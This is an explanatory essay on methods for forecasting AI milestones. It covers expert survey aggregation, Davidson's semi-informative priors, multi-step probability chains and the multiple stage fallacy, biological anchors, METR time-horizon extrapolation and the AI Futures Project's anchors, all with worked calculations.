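Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and combines the answers, because readers were mostly seeing the earlier forecast, HLMI. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

He gives the two questions equal weight. He also takes the median of the individual probabilities for each year, whereas AI Impacts takes the average. The table compares his result with his reconstruction of the original method. That reconstruction puts the FAOL median in 2110, compared with the published 2116.

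| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches 80% before either of the forecasts it replaces because it uses the median. By 2110, his curve has already passed 80%, while the averaged curves are at 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL. An equal mix of those two would be at 65%.

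Suppose five people give probabilities of 10%, 60%, 95%, 100% and 100% for some distant year. The average is 73%, but the median is 95%, because the median doesn't depend on how doubtful the two sceptics are. For an early year, when most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, the median is below the average. Adamczewski's curve therefore starts rising later and finishes rising sooner.

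He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether he combines people's probabilities or their years. Averaging the years would not work because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among respondents who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. But no method of combining the answers gives a typical opinion on FAOL, because there hardly is one. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents has probabilities near zero and another near 100%.

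Adamczewski is more persuasive about how to report the result. He recommends quoting two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single median year. Where there is room, he would also report how much the experts disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of their answers ranged from 25% to 100%.

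In his shortest version, he leaves out the probabilities and says only that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Readers could easily mistake those years for outer limits, although the forecast includes a 40% chance of a date outside that range.

Quoting two dates would work just as well without combining the questions. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the dates would be 2031 and 2110, which describe the forecast much better than 2047 alone. Combining the HLMI answers with those for full automation of labor (FAOL) makes sense if respondents had the same event in mind and the wording caused their answers to differ. But if HLMI respondents were thinking of nearly every task and FAOL respondents of the very last job, the combined dates of 2048 and 2103 don't apply to either milestone. Someone preparing for machines that can do nearly everything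 would then do better to use the HLMI answers, which reach a 20% chance in 2031, 17 years before the combined forecast does.

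## Base rates and chains of required steps

Survey respondents rarely show how they reached a date. With two other methods, forecasters show the whole calculation, so a reader who disagrees with one number can change it and see how the answer changes. In the first, the forecaster asks how often comparable projects have succeeded. In the second, she lists every step that must succeed and multiplies the probabilities. Neither method extrapolates from trends in AI capabilities.

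### Each year as a trial

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Since then, she has heard only how much effort goes into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability she should give to AGI by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is close to HLMI, but excludes physical work. A prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence, and Davidson called his semi-informative because it uses only a little history.

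Tom Davidson treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Applied to AGI, it gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2036. But as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, anyone using the rule at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop would have had to assign a 50% probability to AGI within a year and 91% within ten years.

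Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-trial chance, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). To find the chance of m more failures in a row, multiply the chances of failing each year:

(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+m−2)/(N+n+m−1).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (N−1+n)/(N−1+n+m). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is whatever remains:

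m / (N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central choice for N was 300. There had been 64 years of failure by the end of 2020 and there were 16 years left until the end of 2036, so the chance is

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4%.

At the start, the forecaster gives AGI roughly even odds of arriving within N years, since the probability is N/(2N − 1), which is close to a half. After n years without AGI, the forecaster gives even odds of it arriving within the next N − 1 + n years. With Davidson's numbers that is 363 years, so the median year is 2383.

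(The formula assumes a particular speed of learning from failure, which Davidson preferred. A forecaster who was surer of her first estimate would lower it more slowly. In Epoch AI's example, 100 failures reduce a first-trial chance of 1/100 to 1/200 at the preferred speed but only to 1/110 at a slower one.)

### Where the inputs come from

The first-trial chance matters far more than the start date, at least for the low chances Davidson favoured. The formula gives these probabilities of AGI by 2036:

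| First-trial chance | Counting failures from 1956 | Counting failures from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Someone who initially expected AGI to take about 1,000 years learns little from 20 years of failure, or even from 64. The long failure to build AGI is therefore a weaker argument for pessimism than it sounds. Davidson found that it is evidence against probabilities above about 15% by 2036 but does not justify one below 5%. To arrive at 1%, a forecaster must have expected before the research began that AGI would take about 1,500 years, so most of her pessimism does not come from the failures.

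To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes, groups of past cases that AGI might resemble. He put most weight on ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Such fields often succeed within decades, so he thought the chance of AGI in the field's first 50 years should be at least 5%. Setting 50/(N − 1 + 50) equal to 0.05 gives an N of about 950, which implies a 1% to 2% chance of AGI by 2036.

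Davidson's second class was technologies that transformed work and society, and he found only two good candidates, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, which would put the chance for a 16-year period at about 0.3%. He instead assumed that such transformations are more likely in years of faster technological progress, and so allowed up to 9%, 30 times as much, based on the same two events.

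The other two classes had less influence. Davidson again capped the probability of AGI at 9%, so that the same reasoning, applied to other exciting technologies, would not predict more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. He got 6% from notable mathematical conjectures, which might resemble AGI if it needs one deep insight. Reviewers proposed further classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and cheaply turning lead into gold. Nobody has a rule for choosing between the classes, and Davidson describes the resulting numbers as highly subjective.

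### From 4% to 8%

A calendar year is a poor unit if researchers get much more done in some years than in others. Davidson therefore also counted trials by effort, with each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research so far as one trial. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4.3% a year, but his preferred source put the growth in AI at 11%. At that rate, each calendar year holds about two and a half years of typical growth. A simplified version of his calculation multiplies both the 64 past years and the 16 future ones by 2.5:

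40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 40/499, or 8%.

The past failures count for more as well, but the result still doubles, because the largest number in the denominator, 299, stays the same.

He then counted trials by the computing power used to develop AI systems. That had been growing faster still, because computation was getting cheaper and companies had begun to spend more on it, and the central estimate rose to 15%. (Here computing power only sets how many trials take place. Other forecasters estimate how much of it AGI would need.)

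Open Philanthropy's full version of the report gives the weights he used to combine these figures. Each way of counting trials gets 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all:

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%.

Davidson made two further adjustments, which barely changed the total. He gave some weight to a start date of 2000 and reduced the weight of any approach under which AGI would probably have arrived already. His central estimate was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, so the combined forecast does not reach 50% this century.

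### What the trials leave out

Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know what AI systems can do, so the forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed year can only fall as years pass without it. In the 4% calculation, n + m stays the same, so the denominator remains 379 while m shrinks. If 2026 ends without AGI, the chance by 2036 falls to 10/379, or 2.6%. The Metaculus forecasters who moved their median for AGI decades closer after 2020 were reacting to what the new systems could do, whereas in Davidson's formula the years from 2021 to 2026 are six more failures, weighted the same as the six after Dartmouth.

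The formula also hardly distinguishes easier milestones from harder ones. Nobody had built TED-AI or fully automated labour by 2020, so both have the same record of failure, and only the choice of N could give them different probabilities. Epoch AI lists this among the method's weaknesses.

Davidson knew that he was ignoring relevant evidence, and offered the result as a starting point to adjust. Suppose a forecaster starts from his 8% and thinks that everything that has happened in AI since 2020 is five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Her odds rise from 8:92 to 40:92, a probability of about 30%. The factor of five is her own judgement of AI progress, and it now affects the result more than the choice between most of Davidson's inputs. His figure is still useful because it shows how strong the new evidence must be to support a higher forecast, such as a factor of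 about 100 to reach 90%.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Davidson also tried a version in which researchers had to achieve several goals to build AGI. It produced much the same probability of AGI by 2036, because he assumed nothing about how many of the goals they had already met. A forecaster who names the goals and judges each one can get a very different probability.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. Their milestone is AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. These tasks include physical work, so the milestone is harder to reach than Davidson's. An expensive superhuman system would not count, nor would a cheap one that did some tasks well and others badly. They divided the route to this milestone into ten steps.

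| Step, to be completed by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
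| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.06%, and the five about avoiding derailment to 37.7%. The product of all ten is 0.4%.

When ten probabilities are multiplied together, a small change to each one makes a large difference to the product. If each step had a 75% chance, the overall probability would be 6%, and at 90% it would be 35%. The ten probabilities in the table give the same product as ten steps at about 58% each. For an overall probability of 10%, that figure would have to rise to 79%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered unreasonably high.

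They gave AGI a 41% chance by 2100, about twice Davidson's central figure for an easier milestone, so they are not especially pessimistic about the long run. For 2043, however, Davidson's formula with N at 300 gives 23/(299 + 64 + 23), or 6%, which is 15 times their estimate. Their argument is therefore mainly that twenty years is too short for so many things to go right.

### The multiple stage fallacy

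In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes the chance of passing all six 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

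Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, calls this error the multiple stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out three ways in which it makes the product too small:

- People judge a later stage as the world looks today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already succeeded.
- They treat every stage as necessary and leave out other routes to the same result.
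- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so every stage they add pulls the product down.

Arbital concedes that 2% may have been a reasonable estimate for Trump in 2015. The more likely mistake was assuming that, after winning four stages, he would still have only a 50% chance of winning the fifth.

Multiplication itself is valid if each probability assumes success at the earlier steps. The chance that A, B and C all happen is exactly P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they followed this rule, and that they would have given some of the later steps far lower chances without that assumption.

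The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, had made the same reply when Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics works (that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death). He had written in a footnote that every step was conditional on the ones before, and he had applied this in practice. For instance, he thought the cost of running a revived mind on a computer was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. But he admitted that it is really hard to imagine a surprising success as vividly as if one had seen it happen, and he trusted such estimates less for this reason.

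His admission leads to the rejoinder that calling a number conditional does not make it so. An invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is an easy problem, in which case each of three steps has a 90% chance, and a 70% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 20% chance. Before anything has happened, each step has a 41% chance. Success at the first step is evidence that the problem is easy, so the second step should get 66%, and after two successes the third should get 83%. The correct product is

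0.41 × 0.66 × 0.83 = 0.22, or 22%.

A forecaster may understand the rule and label all three probabilities "given the earlier steps", but if she leaves each at 41%, their product is 7%, a third of the right answer.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that appeared eight days after the paper, claims that the method gives systematically low answers. jefftk thought nobody had collected enough examples to know. He pointed out that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, with fairly good results. However, a business can count how many people pass each step, while forecasters have no such data on how many civilisations with AGI algorithms went on to build cheap robots. Splitting an event into alternatives can also mislead, by making the answer too high. Someone who lists ten separate routes to AGI and gives each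 a 10% chance gets 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, but may have reached that figure only by adding routes until the total looked high.

### Which steps the objection affects

Of the three errors, failing to condition on earlier steps matters most for the steps on learning, cost, robots and chips. Once the algorithms for AGI exist, investors would pour money into chips, and AI could probably help design robots and better training methods. The first step may also overlap with the next two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained that their 60% was for algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. That 60% would then already include some of the doubt about slow learning and high computing needs, and they may have counted it again in the 40% and 16%.

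Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer this objection well on timing. If the algorithms arrive in 2038, only about five years remain before 2043 to train systems for nearly every job, no matter how much money is invested. Success at the first step therefore suggests that the later steps are easier, but it is little help in estimating how much time is left for them. A chain of yes-or-no steps with one shared deadline accounts for this poorly. A forecaster can account for it directly by adding up the time between stages.

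Other routes matter more for some steps than for others. An AI that was very good at AI research could work out how to make other systems learn quickly, even if human researchers had not. Cost and chip production can also compensate for each other, because AI that needs a tenth of the computing power also needs a tenth of the chips. But the objection fails for robots, because the milestone covers nearly all valuable tasks and can't be reached without them. It would succeed against using the same table for TED-AI, which doesn't need robots.

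The chances of avoiding war, pandemic and depression depend less on how AI develops than the chances of the other steps do, and forecasters can compare them with the historical record. The estimates range from 70% to 95%, so an aversion to extreme numbers has probably not distorted them much. They do depend on when AGI arrives, because a war in 2041 can't delay AGI that arrived in 2035.

As a rough test, suppose someone accepts the 60% for algorithms and all five chances of avoiding derailment, but thinks the table's figures for the other four steps are too low, given success at the first. She gives 80% for learning speed, 60% for cost, 80% for robots and 70% for chips. Her total is 6%, which is 15 times the table's 0.4%. The objection is strong enough to discredit the 0.4%, but she still thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is very unlikely.

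### Learning speed and cost since 2023

The 40% probability for learning speed rested on a contrast between games and the physical world. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game and score the result at almost no cost. Self-driving cars learned to drive more slowly than teenagers do, because simulated roads are imperfect and feedback from real ones is expensive. Critics replied that developers can run thousands of copies of a system in parallel, and that people need only tens of hours to learn a new physical skill such as driving.

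Since then, progress has mostly been faster on tasks where feedback is easy to get than on physical work. Developers have used large-scale trial and error to train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in 2025. Models have also improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Feedback is easy to get in both cases, so they support a higher probability for desk work. They are much weaker evidence about physical work, where Metaculus forecasters in 2025 still thought a reliable household robot was years away.

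Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the cost step would require software and hardware together to beat current cost efficiency, the brain's efficiency or both by a factor of at least 100,000. Critics thought this overstated the computation needed for human-level work, since AI already matched people at some visual tasks with far less computation than a comparison with the brain would suggest.

OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of GPT-4's output in March 2023. In July 2024, it charged 60 cents for the same amount of output from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model of broadly similar ability. Newer models often write many more tokens while working through a hard problem, which offsets some of the saving from this hundredfold drop. Even at the 2023 price, $25 bought about 400,000 tokens, far more than anyone can write in an hour, so the $25 limit was never much of an obstacle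 for work that models can already do. The 16% estimate was about a system that can do nearly everything. No such system exists yet, so the step remains untested, but the evidence from desk work makes 16% look too low.

Someone who now assigned 90% to both the learning speed and cost steps, and left the other eight alone, would get an overall probability of 5%. Most of their remaining doubt would come from algorithms, robots and the supply of chips and power.

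## Dating a milestone by a measured trend

A forecaster who has a measurement of AI progress can extend it to the date of a milestone. She chooses a quantity that has grown steadily, called an anchor, and decides what value of it would mark the milestone. If the quantity keeps doubling at the same pace, the wait is

log₂(threshold / present value) × time per doubling.

The forecaster is unsure of both the threshold and the pace, so she assigns probabilities to a range of values for each, and the formula turns them into a range of dates. This forecast changes whenever a new model comes out, unlike one based on a count of years without success.

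### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this method in 2020 to forecast transformative AI. She used the computation needed to train an AI system as her quantity and based her thresholds on biology. Her lowest threshold, about 10²⁴ operations, was the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, assuming about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems had done during evolution. She put most of her probability between the two, on estimates of the computation needed to train an artificial network about as capable as a brain.

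She then projected how quickly developers would reach the required amount of computation as chips became cheaper, companies spent more and better algorithms reduced the amount needed. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate research would be enough.

She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which turned out to be much too cautious. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, training becomes 16 times as efficient if the computation needed halves every two and a half years, and about 33,000 times as efficient if it halves every eight months.

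The thresholds did not help much in dating advanced AI either. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a brain performs during a human upbringing, yet GPT-4 did not transform the world. The highest threshold is still far out of reach. Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that little can be inferred from one about how much the other needs. Later forecasters still projected computation, but they used measurements of what AI can do instead of comparisons with the brain.

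### METR's time horizon

The measurement forecasters use most is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper combined three sets of tasks, from software chores that take a few seconds to research problems that take an expert a day. METR timed skilled people on the tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which the curve passes those success rates. These lengths are human working times, and a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person a day.

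Most AI tests are useful for only a few years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Human working time gives easy and hard tests a common scale, so METR could draw one trend from 2019 onwards, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that many readers took this as proof that AGI would arrive within five years, although METR's study provides little information about AGI.

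The measured pace depends on the tasks as well as the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR replaced part of its task set in January 2026. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time on the new tasks was 89 days.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

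| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

In METR's data, the 50% time horizon doubled in the two months between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew by only four minutes. The amount of progress measured over that period therefore depends heavily on which success rate is used.

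The interval for Opus 4.6 is also very wide. Its ends are three and a half doublings apart, or 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

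Longer tasks would help, but researchers have to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. If each task took a work-year of 2,000 hours, the timing would take 200,000 hours, or 100 work-years.

METR extended its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some of the new tasks would, by METR's estimate, take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about one work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The newest models can therefore be measured again, but the measurements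 rest partly on estimates of how long people would take.

### From 16 hours to a work-year

Suppose a forecaster decides that AI will reach a milestone when its 50% time horizon is one work-year, or 2,000 hours. She starts from 16 hours in March 2026. Seven doublings give

16 × 2⁷ = 2,048 hours.

At four months each, the seven doublings take 28 months, until July 2028. At 89 days each, they take about 20 months, until late 2027. If the forecaster requires three work-years instead of one, she needs another 1.6 doublings (log₂3), which add about six months at the slower pace.

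To get probabilities, she has to admit more than one threshold and more than one pace. In this invented example, each combination gives a date:

| Horizon required | 89 days per doubling | 4 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a work-year | May 2027 | November 2027 | February 2029 |
| One work-year | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten work-years | September 2028 | August 2029 | March 2032 |

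Say she gives 50% to a threshold of one work-year and 25% to each of the other two thresholds, and 50% to a pace of four months and 25% to each of the other two paces. If the threshold and the pace are independent, she multiplies the two percentages for each cell. The July 2028 cell then gets 25% and each corner of the table gets about 6%. Adding up the cells gives a 31% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, a median of July 2028 and a 94% chance by the end of 2030. A real model would use smooth ranges instead of three values, but the calculation is the same.

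The choice between these paces depends on why the horizon has grown so fast. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed much of this to reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by trial and error. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which is the pace Faisal relays for November 2026, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then.

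AI could sustain the pace of progress by contributing to research. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's internal index of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If they are right, the pace should fall when companies can no longer increase their budgets so quickly.

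### Kokotajlo's lower requirement

Kokotajlo made both kinds of change in April 2026. He cut the 80% time horizon he required for Automated Coder (AC) from three work-years to one, and shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Both changes helped move his AC median more than a year earlier, to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project says other reasons for the shift include METR's revised tasks and data on new models.

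A straight-line calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. His requirement concerns the 80% horizon, so the count starts from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes rather than from 16 hours. Reaching three work-years from there takes about 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 49 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one work-year removes 1.6 doublings, which cuts the 49 months to 43. The faster pace therefore saves about a year and a half, and the lower requirement about half a year.

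On this calculation, AC arrives in about September 2029, more than a year after his actual median. His model gives an earlier date because it includes AI speeding up AI research and later doublings taking less time. The growth curve therefore affects the date at least as much as the requirement does, and critics focused on it in 2025.

### Growth that speeds up

The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave a large share of its probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total time for all future doublings is

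4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months.

Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon reaches one work-year after 21 months rather than 28, and a thousand work-years by about the end of 2028. It becomes infinite after 40 months. The choice of threshold then has little effect on the forecast date, because the curve soon passes every finite value.

In June 2025, titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected that neither theory nor data justified this curve. The curve fitted METR's record of older models poorly when extended backwards. titotal also showed that quite different curves fit the few available data points about equally well but give very different dates.

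Lifland, replying for the authors, conceded some errors but defended superexponential growth. He argued that an AI as capable as people at every length of task would have no limit on its horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon has to become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen under plain exponential growth. Human skills suggest something similar, since someone who can run a project for five years probably needs few new abilities to run it for ten.

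The reply gives a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time, and those assumptions determine the date. The authors replaced the model in December 2025, but the disagreement about the curve remained. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project still counted this issue among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because people's views on it lead to vastly different predictions.

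### Three anchors for one milestone

The group's August 2026 update therefore adds two anchors alongside the time horizon. All three feed the same model, which measures progress in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Each anchor is used to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, and the model projects when developers will have that much.

The authors give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they project the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

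log₂19 × 5 = 21 months,

so AC arrives in about May 2028. The full model puts the uplift at AC nearer 32. Using 32 in the simple calculation delays AC by less than four months, so a disagreement about the threshold is cheap.

Today's uplift is harder to agree on. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would move AC to 2030, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

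The pace is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Mythos Preview was also ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the pace is slower.

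The remaining anchor is the leading AI company's annual revenue. The authors find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They then guess what revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. If revenue grew sixfold a year, which is within the range the authors expect, a tenfold error in the guess would shift the date by about 15 months.

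It makes sense to use several anchors because they fail in different ways. Time horizon can be measured, but it is unclear what value corresponds to AC. Uplift has a clearer threshold, but estimates of it rely on engineers' self-reports. The forecast is a weighted mixture of the model's results under each anchor.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because the anchors share a model, so a shortage of chips would delay all of them, and the same few people chose the inputs. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift results before he set his uplift inputs.

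They also adjust the model's output. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group shortened its timelines again in November 2026.

### The threshold is still a judgement

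A measured trend gives a date only after someone has decided what value marks the milestone, and nobody can measure that value in advance. AC depends on whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. No company has faced that choice with an AI whose horizon is a work-year, so no data connect the horizon to the preference. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires for AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That may be a sound reason, but the new number rests on the same kind of judgement a forecaster makes about a milestone described in words.

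The number could be badly wrong if METR's tasks differ from the work in question. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every task and that few tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and unrepresentative. METR's November tests support part of this objection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. An AI could have a very long horizon on programming tasks that a computer can score while a company still needed people to decide what to build.

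Records from inside AI companies suggest a large gap too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI handles research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference arises because tasks are measured by how long they take people, and an expert who knows the code may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the milestone by five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

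OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that make this less clear. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that takes four to eight hours. Fitting a curve of METR's type to each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the task lengths OpenAI reports. Still, the pattern resembles the one in METR's own data, with AI getting much better at long tasks it often fails and only slightly better at doing short ones dependably. If AC requires dependable work, as Kokotajlo's 80% requirement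 assumes, projections from the 50% horizon are likely to be too early.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as large an improvement as going from tasks that take one work-year to tasks that take two. Ability may therefore not be improving steadily even if the length of tasks AI can complete is growing steadily.

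Writing the threshold as a number still lets forecasters calculate how much a disagreement about it changes the date. If the time horizon doubles every four months, two forecasters whose thresholds differ by a factor of ten will have dates 13 months apart. Disagreements about the shape of the curve can produce much larger gaps. The AI Futures Project also allows that no finite time horizon may correspond to AC. If the forecaster in the invented example gave that possibility 20%, and assumed that the milestone would then come after 2032 or never, her median would move only from July to September 2028, but her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would fall from 94% to 75%.

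## From an early milestone to a late one

Measured trends work best for milestones that are not far beyond what AI can already do. No trend line runs all the way to superintelligence, so forecasters usually date a late milestone in two parts. They forecast the date of an earlier milestone, often AC, and then the gap between that milestone and the later one. Both parts are probability distributions, so forecasters have to add distributions rather than single numbers.

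In an invented example, a forecaster gives the early milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 30% in 2028, 30% in 2029 and 20% later. She gives the gap a 30% chance of being zero years, 30% for one year, 20% for two and 20% for more. If the gap does not depend on when the early milestone arrives, she multiplies the two chances to get the chance of each combination. Each cell shows when the late stage would arrive and how likely that combination is:

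| Early milestone | No gap (30%) | One year (30%) | Two years (20%) | More (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (20%) | 2027: 6% | 2028: 6% | 2029: 4% | after 2029: 4% |
| 2028 (30%) | 2028: 9% | 2029: 9% | 2030: 6% | after 2030: 6% |
| 2029 (30%) | 2029: 9% | 2030: 9% | 2031: 6% | after 2031: 6% |
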